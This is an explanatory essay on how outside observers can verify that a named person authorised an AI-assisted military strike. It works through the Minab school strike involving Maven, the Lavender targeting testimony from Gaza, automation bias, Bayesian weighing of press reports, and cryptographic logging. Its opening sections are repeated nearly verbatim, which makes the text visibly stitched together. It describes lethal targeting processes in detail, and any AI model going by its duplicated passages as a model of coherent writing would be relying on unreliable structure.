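# How outside observers can verify that a named person authorised an AI system's action

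## What an outside observer has to establish

An AI system's action has human authorisation when a person entitled to approve that specific action did so before it happened. Armed forces, governments and companies that use such systems often say publicly that software may find the target or score the claim, but a person decides. An outside observer is anyone who does not belong to the organisation that acted, such as a court, a journalist, a treaty inspector, a foreign state, a supplier or a victim. Most outside observers depend on second-hand reports from people who did not witness the approval or who pass on what others told them.

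Verifying authorisation has become more pressing as armed forces adopt decision-support systems, which sift data and propose actions for a person to accept or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that US commanders reportedly used one, called Maven, in the war against Iran and received in minutes information that once took hours or days to reach them. An approval given at that speed may be a careful decision or a formality, and both look the same to an outside observer.

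Take an invented case. An AI-assisted system picks out a building in a border town from drone footage, and a missile destroys it. Next morning a spokesman says that Colonel X approved the strike. An investigator from the country where the missile fell has the text of that statement and two press reports, both naming the colonel. She cannot interview him, and nobody will show her the launcher's logs. Before she can write "Colonel X authorised this strike" under her own name, she needs answers to six questions:

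1. Person: which individual gave the approval?
2. Authority: did the rules then in force entitle that individual to give it?
3. Action: did the approval cover this strike, or only a class of strikes?
4. Time: did the approval come before the strike, and was it still valid when the missile flew?
5. Judgement: did the person have the information, the time and the freedom to refuse?
6. Link: does the strike that took place match the strike that the person approved?

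### Where the answers come apart

The spokesman has said, at most, who authorised the action, and even that answer may be weaker than it sounds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary firm which claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server that issues permissions held none for sending that attachment to that recipient. The log entry shows only that the software registered a confirmation from that account. Colonel X's approval may likewise have come through a login whose password a duty officer also knows.

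Authority depends on rules that change. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking permissions in business and other transactions, has software look up each approver in a versioned record of who may approve what and confirm that the entry is still current whenever someone relies on it. The protocol treats human delegates and AI agents alike in this respect.

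## What an outside observer has to establish

A person has authorised an AI system's action if they were entitled to approve that specific action and did so before it happened. Armed forces, governments and companies that use such systems often say publicly that software may find the target or score the claim, but a person decides. An outside observer is anyone who does not belong to the organisation that acted, such as a court, a journalist, a treaty inspector, a foreign state, a supplier or a victim. Most outside observers depend on second-hand reports from people who did not witness the approval themselves.

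The matter has become more pressing as armed forces adopt decision-support systems, programs that sift data and propose a course of action for a person to accept or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that US commanders reportedly used one, Maven, in the war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days to reach them arrived in minutes. An approval given at that speed can be a careful decision or a formality, and the two look the same to an outside observer.

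Take an invented case. An AI-assisted system picks out a building in a border town from drone footage, and a missile destroys it. Next morning a spokesman says that Colonel X approved the strike. An investigator from the country where the missile fell has the text of that statement and two press reports, both naming the colonel. She cannot interview him, and nobody will show her the launcher's logs. Before she can write "Colonel X authorised this strike" under her own name, she needs answers to six questions:

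1. Person: which individual gave the approval?
2. Authority: did the rules then in force entitle that individual to give it?
3. Action: did the approval cover this strike, or only a class of strikes?
4. Time: did the approval come before the strike, and was it still valid when the missile flew?
5. Judgement: did the person have the information, the time and the freedom to refuse?
6. Link: does the strike that took place match the strike that the person approved?

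### Where the answers come apart

The spokesman has, at most, answered the question of who authorised the action, and even that answer may be weaker than it sounds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server that issues permissions had no confirmation for that recipient and attachment. The log entry shows only that the software registered a confirmation from that account. Colonel X may also have a login, and a duty officer who knows the password could use it to confirm an action in the colonel's name.

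The rules that determine who can authorise an action change over time, so an observer has to establish which ones applied. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks each approver against a versioned record of who may approve what, and checks again that the entry is current whenever someone relies on it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update that directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Someone investigating a strike from that year would need the version in force on the day of the strike. An official who approves a type of weapon has not authorised any particular strike with it, so the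 investigator would also have to distinguish between those two kinds of approval.

Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. If Colonel X approved "any rocket launcher in the northern sector before dawn", he approved a class of targets, and the system selected the building.

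An approval can fail on time and link even when it meets every other requirement. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The commander had the authority to approve an attack on that specific group and did so in advance. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank somewhere in the area, and whether the commander is responsible if the swarm hits something it should not. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) similarly separates four kinds of evidence for software: who an agent is, what authority someone passed to it, whether a concrete request was permitted, and what the agent then did. Verifying the commander's identity therefore does not establish which target the commander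 approved.

### Lawfulness, good judgement and denials

Even if the investigator gets all six answers and they favour the spokesman, the strike may still be a crime. McFarland explains in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that the law of war requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions that minimise harm to civilians. A court therefore needs to know who decided, but only as a first step. Conversely, an unauthorised launch can hit a lawful target.

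An authorised decision can still be a bad one. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Kahn and colleagues write, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, and the crew overrode it. On the question of judgement, an observer has to establish only whether the approver was in a position to decide, and people in that position often decide badly.

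A claim that nobody ordered an action also needs evidence. Zhao gives a sensible rule for claims about an absence: a missing approval counts as a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period. If a storage failure destroyed the log for the relevant hour, the verdict should be "undecidable". Proof that a missile chose its own target does not show that nobody gave an order, because an officer may have launched it knowing it would do so.

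### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A human is "out of the loop" when the system selects and attacks targets with no person taking part. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* draws the same distinctions. Just Security roughly matches "in" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to its operator-supervised ones, but warns that people use all these terms loosely.

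Being "in the loop" can involve very different amounts of human effort. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person picks the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program offers several targets and the person chooses among them. At the third, the program picks the target and the person can only approve or refuse. Colonel X would be "in the loop" at any of these three levels. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) leaves open whether approving a machine's proposal is enough to count as taking part in the decision.

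Supervising a system from "on the loop" is difficult. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group, argues that an operator with only a short time to veto will suppress doubts and look for confirmation. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* cite the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Boulanin and colleagues, who date the incidents to 2003, blame them on a related weakness, that a person who has only been monitoring cannot grasp the situation fast enough in a crisis.

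All three labels describe how a system is set up to be used, which is poor evidence of what happened on a particular occasion. The Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, and its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Just Security reports that in the field, the operator has made the final decision on each target. An investigator who had a piece of the drone could not tell from it which mode the crew had used.

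### Nominal approval and automation bias

Approval is nominal when a record names a person who did no real review. Colonel X might release thirty targets with one click without opening the files. Or he might read every file carefully and still make a mistake through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Kahn and colleagues describe its two usual forms: people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, or they act on wrong advice.

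The experimental evidence on automation bias is decent, though little of it comes from soldiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In computational pathology, where software helps specialists read tissue images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made the effects of automation bias more severe but did not make it more frequent.

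Training may reduce the bias. Kahn and colleagues gave an imaginary target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to 702 members of the public in nine countries, and the cadets were less prone to the bias. But the survey took a median of twelve minutes and earned a small amount of course credit, so it did not closely resemble a real strike. Earlier research that they cite found that people made more of these errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so a better system can weaken the human check.

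None of this shows the investigator what Colonel X was thinking. His history of refusals would help. If he turned down 30 of the last 200 proposals, he was evidently able to say no, but a record of 200 approvals would be equally consistent with an excellent system and with a colonel who approved everything without scrutiny.

### The kinds of evidence

An official statement is the easiest evidence for an observer to get and for the organisation to produce. It comes from the party with the most at stake, but it also commits the organisation to an account that later evidence can contradict. Testimony from insiders, either the colonel himself or the operator beside him, is the most direct evidence on the question of judgement. But insiders also forget, protect themselves and settle scores, and when a journalist shields a source, readers can't easily tell how much that person saw.

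Physical evidence mainly shows what the weapon did. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lists flight logs, altitude data and video from downed drones, and suggests that a reaction too fast for a human may indicate autonomy. A drone that cannot receive remote input very probably operated autonomously. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and wreckage seldom identifies the person who authorised the action.

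The actor's own records can include names, times and coordinates, whether the actor hands them over or a foreign intelligence service intercepts them, but the actor wrote them and could have falsified them. ICRAC (2018) proposed that weapons keep tamper-proof records of each engagement, which a treaty body could request when it had grounds for suspicion. A later proposal adds hashes to such records. Commitments fix a record's contents before anyone disputes them, which limits what the actor can rewrite. Records kept by another party, such as the operator of a communications network, are valuable because the actor did not write them.

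### How three reports can count as one

The investigator has three items that name Colonel X, but they may not count as three separate pieces of evidence. She can check this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. The rule multiplies her initial odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

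Suppose the observer starts at even odds (1 to 1) that the colonel approved the strike. Suppose also that a report naming him is three times as likely if he approved it as if he did not, say 60% against 20%. If the three reports are independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

Now suppose both newspapers only repeated the spokesman's briefing. Once he had spoken, they would have printed the colonel's name whether or not it was right, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are 1 × 3 × 1 × 1, or 3 to 1, and the probability is 75%. Fifty more articles from the same briefing would leave it at 75%. If one reporter had her own independent source, with the same ratio of 3, the odds would be 9 to 1, or 90%. Independence is a strict condition, so two officers who both heard the story from the colonel's deputy count as one source.

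Even the ratio of 3 may be too high for the spokesman's statement. If his ministry would name a colonel in 90% of cases where one had approved and in 75% of cases where none had, the ratio is 1.2, and the statement raises the observer's confidence from 50% to about 55%. These figures cover only whether the colonel gave an approval. If the observer were 90% sure of each of the six answers, and her doubts were independent, the chance that all six were correct would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%.

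### Hash, signature, time-stamp and commitment

Four cryptographic tools can make a record harder to alter or disown. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, any change to the data changes the code, and the code does not reveal the data. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

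A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that others can check with a matching public key. If Colonel X signs "Strike building 14" and a clerk changes 14 to 15, the check fails. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how investigators could trace signatures on an AI agent's actions back through a chain of delegated keys to a human principal. The signatures show only which key was used, so investigators need other evidence to establish who used it.

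A time-stamp links a hash to a time from a clock that the observer trusts. The ministry sends the hash of the colonel's order to an outside service, which adds the time, 09:58, and signs the two together. If the missile struck at 10:04, the order existed at least six minutes before the strike. A time that the ministry's own computer wrote into the order would be much weaker evidence, because the ministry sets that computer's clock.

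A commitment is a hash that one party hands over early so that another can check the data later. On the night of the strike, the ministry gives a foreign court the hash of its strike record and keeps the record secret. A year later it discloses the record, the court recalculates the hash, and a match shows that nobody has changed the record since that night. An opponent could guess a one-line order by hashing "Strike building 1", "Strike building 2" and so on until one matched, so the ministry has to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveal the number at the end. The parties also have to agree on a single commitment for each strike. Otherwise the ministry could commit to two records, one naming Colonel X and one naming nobody, and later disclose whichever suited it. A match doesn't show that the record was true or complete on the night, so an observer also needs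 a record of the same events kept by a party outside the system.

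## The Minab school strike and the claim that a human made the final decision

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using Maven to help choose their targets. The strike resembles the invented example of Colonel X. Since then, an admiral, a retired general and the head of an AI company have said that a human made, or always makes, the final decision.

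The claim that a human made the final decision is probably right. No public evidence suggests that software launched the missiles on its own, and even the harshest press accounts blame people for approving the strike. But the claim establishes very little, because nobody has publicly said who the person was, and most of those who vouch for a human decision had no way of seeing it.

### The strike and the count of the dead

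The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, has carried out the fullest outside investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school in a US strike and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, adds that fifteen of the dead were six years old and that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

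The mission could not enter Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that the mission had used interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, photographs, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Its report also covers Iran's killing of protesters, so presumably only some of the witnesses spoke about Minab.

Other counts of the dead differ, partly because they date from different times. At a debate in late March, Tehran put the toll at more than 175 (L'Orient Today, *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe*, 2026), and the UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 (UN Geneva, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives a figure of over 165. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, though the breakdown that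 Shalev prints (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155. Gritten (2026), in *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes*, reports at least 177 dead in the two strikes that the mission examined. The second strike hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22, which would leave about 155 for the school.

The mission and the prosecutor both gave exact death tolls, which differed by one. Outsiders can eventually settle such a difference by checking graves and asking families, but an approval usually leaves traces only inside the organisation that gave it.

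Outsiders could also work out whose missile it was. Shalev identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war. Newswav reports that President Trump at first blamed Tehran "or somebody else". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But the military had still not officially accepted responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) appeared in September.

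The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court would need, that the United States had committed a war crime. Accounts differ on which crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) and Shalev both report it as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". An attack is indiscriminate when the attacker fails to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The other charge concerns what the attacker aimed at, so it would require closer evidence about the person who chose the target. The investigators also concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). These findings concern the conduct of a state and its forces, and a prosecutor would still have to identify the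 individual responsible.

### From an intelligence record to a launch

A planned strike starts with a database record, sometimes made years earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps such records on foreign military sites. The school in Minab stood on the same block as buildings that the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) was using. Those buildings were a lawful target, as Just Security explains, and the main factual dispute is about the school building. A DIA database still listed it as military although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to CNN reporting summarised by Particle News. The Decoder reports that someone had also written a note that the site was a school, but the military missed it.

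Planners then turn records into a targeting package, the file that describes a target and the proposed attack on it. According to Newswav, The New York Times reported on 11 March that the DIA had passed the old data to Central Command, which had built a package that included the school building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post article from the same day, in which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike. WRTV's report also relies on an official and one other person who knew the findings.

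Before approval, analysts can compare old and new satellite images of a site. Images of the Minab site showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information also indicated that it was a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison, and that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked for one, but they never assessed the site, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by EconoTimes. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

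The software company Palantir makes Maven, which the Pentagon made a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes Maven as a platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find potential targets, and states that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials told reporters that it also helped to choose weapons. Staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping.

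Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. If the sources are right, the mistake was already in the records before Maven used them, and Maven copied it into a list that busy people trusted.

Next a commander approves the target. A crew then loads the coordinates into the missile and fires it, with little chance of noticing that they belong to a school. By launch, several people have made decisions: whoever left the record unchanged, whoever built the package, whoever approved the target and whoever gave the order to fire. "The final decision" usually means the approval or the order, but the worst mistake at Minab seems to have come much earlier.

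Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help. That would be about 86 seconds per target if a single officer had approved them all without a break, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several officers may have shared the work and they may have approved many targets days before the war began. Nobody has published an approval time for Minab comparable to those that insiders gave for the Lavender system in Gaza.

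### Who has said that a human decided

Seven people, companies or groups of unnamed sources have spoken publicly about the part humans played. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) gives Palantir's position. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports remarks by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, spoke at a conference of the Indian broadcaster NDTV. CNN's account came from three unnamed sources and was carried by KEYT, a local television station, and by The New Arab in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

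| Speaker | Date | What they said | How they could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources of Semafor | March 2026 | Humans, not AI, were to blame | Unclear |
| Admiral Cooper, Central Command | 2026 | Humans approved the strike, in Particle News's paraphrase | He commands the forces involved |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | A human makes the final decision | General practice; he did not know whether his company's model played a part |
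| Unnamed sources of CNN | July 2026 | Senior commanders bypassed warnings and approved strikes, including this one | Unclear |
| Palantir | September 2026 | There is no evidence that its software was at fault | It makes the software |
| Unnamed sources of Bloomberg | By 23 October 2026 | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | They took part in the Pentagon's internal review |
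| David Petraeus | 23 October 2026 | AI helped with targeting, but a person made the call | His own assessment |

None of these speakers is on record as having given the approval or seen someone give it, so the public has no first-hand account of the approval.

Bloomberg's sources come closest to firsthand evidence of the approval. They took part in the internal review, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon's inquiry included interviews with service members who had a role in the strike. The sources may well have read the approval record or heard from the officer who gave the approval. EconoTimes readers are another step away, because they get a summary of Bloomberg's report. The sources' account is also more careful than the headlines, since Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision process and did not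 report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

Only CNN's sources mention the approver's rank. They said "senior" commanders ignored warnings for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. KEYT, The New Arab and The Jerusalem Post all repeat CNN's reporting, so an observer should count it once. CNN's reporting may not be independent of Bloomberg's, because both outlets' sources could have been drawing on the same inquiry.

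Cooper is the only named speaker who could have looked up whether a human made the final decision, but he also has an interest in the answer because he commanded the forces that fired. Particle News quotes him directly on the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but only paraphrases him on the approval. If he said that humans always make the final decision, he was describing a rule, which a paraphrase could easily turn into a much stronger claim about this one strike.

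Petraeus has the experience to know how Central Command approves targets, but he left the Army in 2011, and EconoTimes presents his remark as his own assessment. A retired general who knows that American commanders are supposed to approve every target would say much the same whether the approval was careful, careless or a click on a list of fifty. The remark therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is very weak evidence for any of these possibilities over the others.

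Palantir's statement concerns fault, which is a separate question, and it has some merit. Bloomberg's sources said the false label came from military records, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. A program that passes on a wrong entry has arguably worked correctly. But a company that sells a system for proposing targets also decides how the screen presents them, for example whether a ten-year-old record looks any different from one that an analyst checked last week. If the design encouraged staff to trust the list, the software contributed to the error without malfunctioning. The phrase "no evidence" also offers little reassurance while the Pentagon withholds the main body of evidence.

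In the Pentagon's favour, it opened an inquiry within weeks, interviewed those involved, and has never blamed the machine, which would have been a convenient excuse. But when reporters asked about flaws in the databases, the DIA replied only in general terms that its analysts do thorough work. Much of what officials have said about Minab is similarly general.

### What a model supplier can see

Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this case. His admission that he did not know is first-hand, and it means his claim about human decisions can only describe policy or usual practice.

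His ignorance is plausible, though it may sound evasive, because how much a supplier can see depends on where the model runs. When an ordinary business uses a model over the internet, each request goes to servers that the supplier controls or rents, so the supplier can log the request, the answer, the time and the customer's account, as far as the contract allows. When a military runs a model on a classified network, the requests stay inside that network. The supplier still knows which version it delivered, how that version behaves in tests and what the contract permits, but it doesn't know what anyone asked on a particular morning unless the customer tells it.

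In Maven, the officer uses the model through another company's product. That product, Palantir's software, would control which documents are sent to the model and what happens to the answer, so it would be the better place to look for a record of how a site got onto a list. But if that record is on the military's network, Palantir may also need permission to read it.

If Anthropic had every request, it might find one that asked Claude to summarise forty reports on naval sites in southern Iran, with a time and an account name. That record would help with the question of judgement, because it would show some of the information available to the user. It would not show whether the user read the summary, whether the summary affected the target list, or which commander approved the target an hour later in another program. Even with perfect logs, the model's supplier would struggle to tell an outside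 observer who authorised a strike.

A supplier has more say over the terms of use. Particle News reports that Anthropic has refused to license its models without restrictions and has argued that current models are not reliable enough for lethal decisions. But a ban on a particular use is hard to enforce from outside a classified network. The supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, and this works without the company monitoring them. However, a request to summarise forty reports looks the same whether the reader is writing a history or choosing a target. When the request doesn't reveal a banned use, the supplier has to rely on the customer's word or on a right to inspect the logs.

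### Six questions about one approval

No public account names the officer who approved the school as a target. CNN's phrase "senior commanders" does not identify an individual. Cooper heads the command and is responsible for it, but that does not show that he approved this strike, because a commander can delegate the approval of targets.

It is also unknown whether the person who approved the strike had the authority to do so, and this can hardly be settled until that person is identified. An observer would need the orders in force on 28 February that set out who could approve a strike on that kind of site. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is little help because it covers weapons that select their own targets, and by every account people sent these missiles to a place already on a list. If the approver was as senior as CNN's sources suggest, he or she probably had the authority,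 but that is a guess based on rank.

The approver could have approved the school building as a separate target, the whole IRGC compound with the school included by mistake, or a batch of first-day targets. The New York Times account of a package that included the school building best fits the second possibility, and CNN's report that commanders approved "strikes", in the plural, allows for the third. Any of these would count as human approval in a press statement, but only the first would have required someone to consider that particular building.

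The approval almost certainly came before the launch. Planners choose a cruise missile's destination before it is fired, and this strike came in the opening hour of a war whose first-day targets were on a list. But outside observers haven't seen a time for the approval, so they can't tell how long the officer had to review the target package or how old the package was by then. The information in it was at least ten years out of date.

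There is far more evidence on judgement, but the accounts differ. Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which is typical automation bias. CNN's sources describe almost the opposite. They say senior commanders went ahead despite repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform that the intelligence was old and needed checking.

Both can be true. Staff may have trusted the list and ignored its warnings because the list helped them meet a deadline and the warnings slowed them down. The difference still matters for assigning responsibility. A commander who knowingly set aside a warning made a real but reckless decision, while one who never saw the warning and approved what looked like a routine IRGC site came closer to nominal approval. An observer would want to know whether this particular record carried a warning, whether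 it appeared on the approver's screen, and what happened to officers who sent targets back for checking.

The missiles hit the place that the approver had agreed to hit, as far as anyone has reported, but the description of that place was wrong. The officer had approved an attack on a military facility, and the missiles hit a school. A system that compared only the approved coordinates with the point of impact would report a match. To verify that the approval covered the strike, an observer therefore has to compare the approved description with what was hit, as well as checking the location.

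The law allows for honest mistakes about a target, but it requires attackers to take feasible precautions first. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that US forces failed to take them. The argument is strong against the institution, which had ten years to correct the record and could have compared two photographs. Whether it also holds for the individual who approved the strike depends on what that person saw. Most of that would be known if the approver's screen and choices had been recorded at the time, as in the glass-box proposal for recording human control of attacks.

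### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has most of the missing answers, or is best placed to get them. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that it release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN then found that the military had delayed a fuller intelligence review of the strike. KEYT's version of that story says the DIA was asked to join an initial, "more surface-level" review, and that a more thorough one would probably have helped, given the gaps in the target database. So even the officials writing the report may have lacked a full account of how the false record survived.

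Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 October to ask for the status of the investigation and a date for its public release. He wanted an answer by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

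Legitimate reasons for such a delay can include protecting classified details of how American forces find targets and ensuring a fair process for officers who may face discipline. Neither reason has much to do with an election date, and neither would stop the Pentagon from publishing a short statement of the approver's rank, the time of the approval and the warnings on the record, without naming the approver.

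Central Command has tightened its checks on targets and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. The Decoder mentions the idea of automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This check might well have flagged the school in Minab. It would also add another warning to a system in which commanders had already ignored several, if CNN's sources are right.

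## The Lavender targeting system and approvals given in seconds

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication, Local Call, reported that Israel's army had relied on a program called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Officers who had worked with the program described how they approved its choices, and one said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each. No such witness has spoken publicly about Minab.

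The testimony is good evidence that people approved these targets and that many of those people never judged whether the target was a militant. It does not identify who authorised any particular strike.

### What the six officers described

For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. Abraham uses letters in place of their names. A. and B. served in target operation rooms, and C. used various automated programs. Abraham calls B. a senior source.

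Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. This was the peak number of suspects. Nobody has published how many people the army approved as targets, attacked or killed on the basis of the list.

The officers described roughly this sequence for low-ranking suspects. Lavender marked a person, and an officer checked that the person was male, for instance by listening to a voice. The two groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the man came home. Other software estimated how many civilians were in the house. It took the pre-war number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a house of ten in a half-empty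 district counted as five. If the estimate fell within the permitted limit, the air force could bomb the house.

The 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of how long he spent checking each target's sex. He did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone. But B. also said that permission to bomb depended on the estimate of civilian harm, so the approval involved more than his 20-second check.

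The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. B. said the most common mistake arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking whether the target is male can't catch that mistake, so what B. checked matters more than how long he took. Suppose 1,000 marked names include 100 mistakes, ten of them women. A perfect check would remove the ten women but pass the 90 wrongly marked men, even if the officer listened to each voice for ten minutes.

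### The military's reply

In a written reply to The Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, the IDF (Israel's armed forces) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said the "system" the journalists described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the IDF's directives.

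In its reply, the IDF also said that its procedures required commanders to assess the military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, using the information they had before the strike. It said it did not attack when it expected excessive civilian harm. It defended unguided bombs as standard weapons, said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) reports that a spokesman also said every target needed approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander.

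Much of this describes rules, and it can be true even if officers didn't follow them. But the accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers said that Lavender marked people as militants, which the IDF says none of its systems does. They also said that the army set a fixed number of civilians it would accept killing alongside any junior suspect, without weighing each case individually.

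The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, NAZA, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. An unnamed military official answered by describing seven stages of targeting to i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026):

1. Analysis: analysts gather intelligence and compare sources.
2. Verification: a separate intelligence officer checks the material and decides whether to designate a target.
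3. Planning: other staff choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Legal review: military lawyers assess the plan, impose conditions or send it back.
5. Command decision: an operational commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage and approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Real-time assessment: staff check fresh surveillance or intelligence and can still cancel.
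7. Review: a separate unit assesses the results.

The official said that all the interviewees had worked in analysis and had no access to anything after that stage. A week later the IDF listed its objections to the film, and Ben Kimon (2026) printed them in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. This time the IDF used the name Lavender and described it as "a database that assists intelligence analysts". It said that authorised intelligence officers identify targets and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

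If the seven stages ran as described, B. saw only a small part of the approval. But planning, legal review and the command decision mostly concern how to attack and how many bystanders may die. Lawyers and commanders can question whether the target is a militant, but they would be relying on the intelligence file. The disagreement is therefore mainly about verification. If B. was the verifying officer, verification took 20 seconds and established that the target was a man. If he was an analyst, someone else should have verified the name after him, and Abraham's sources said the check for sex was the only human supervision before the army bombed a junior suspect's house.

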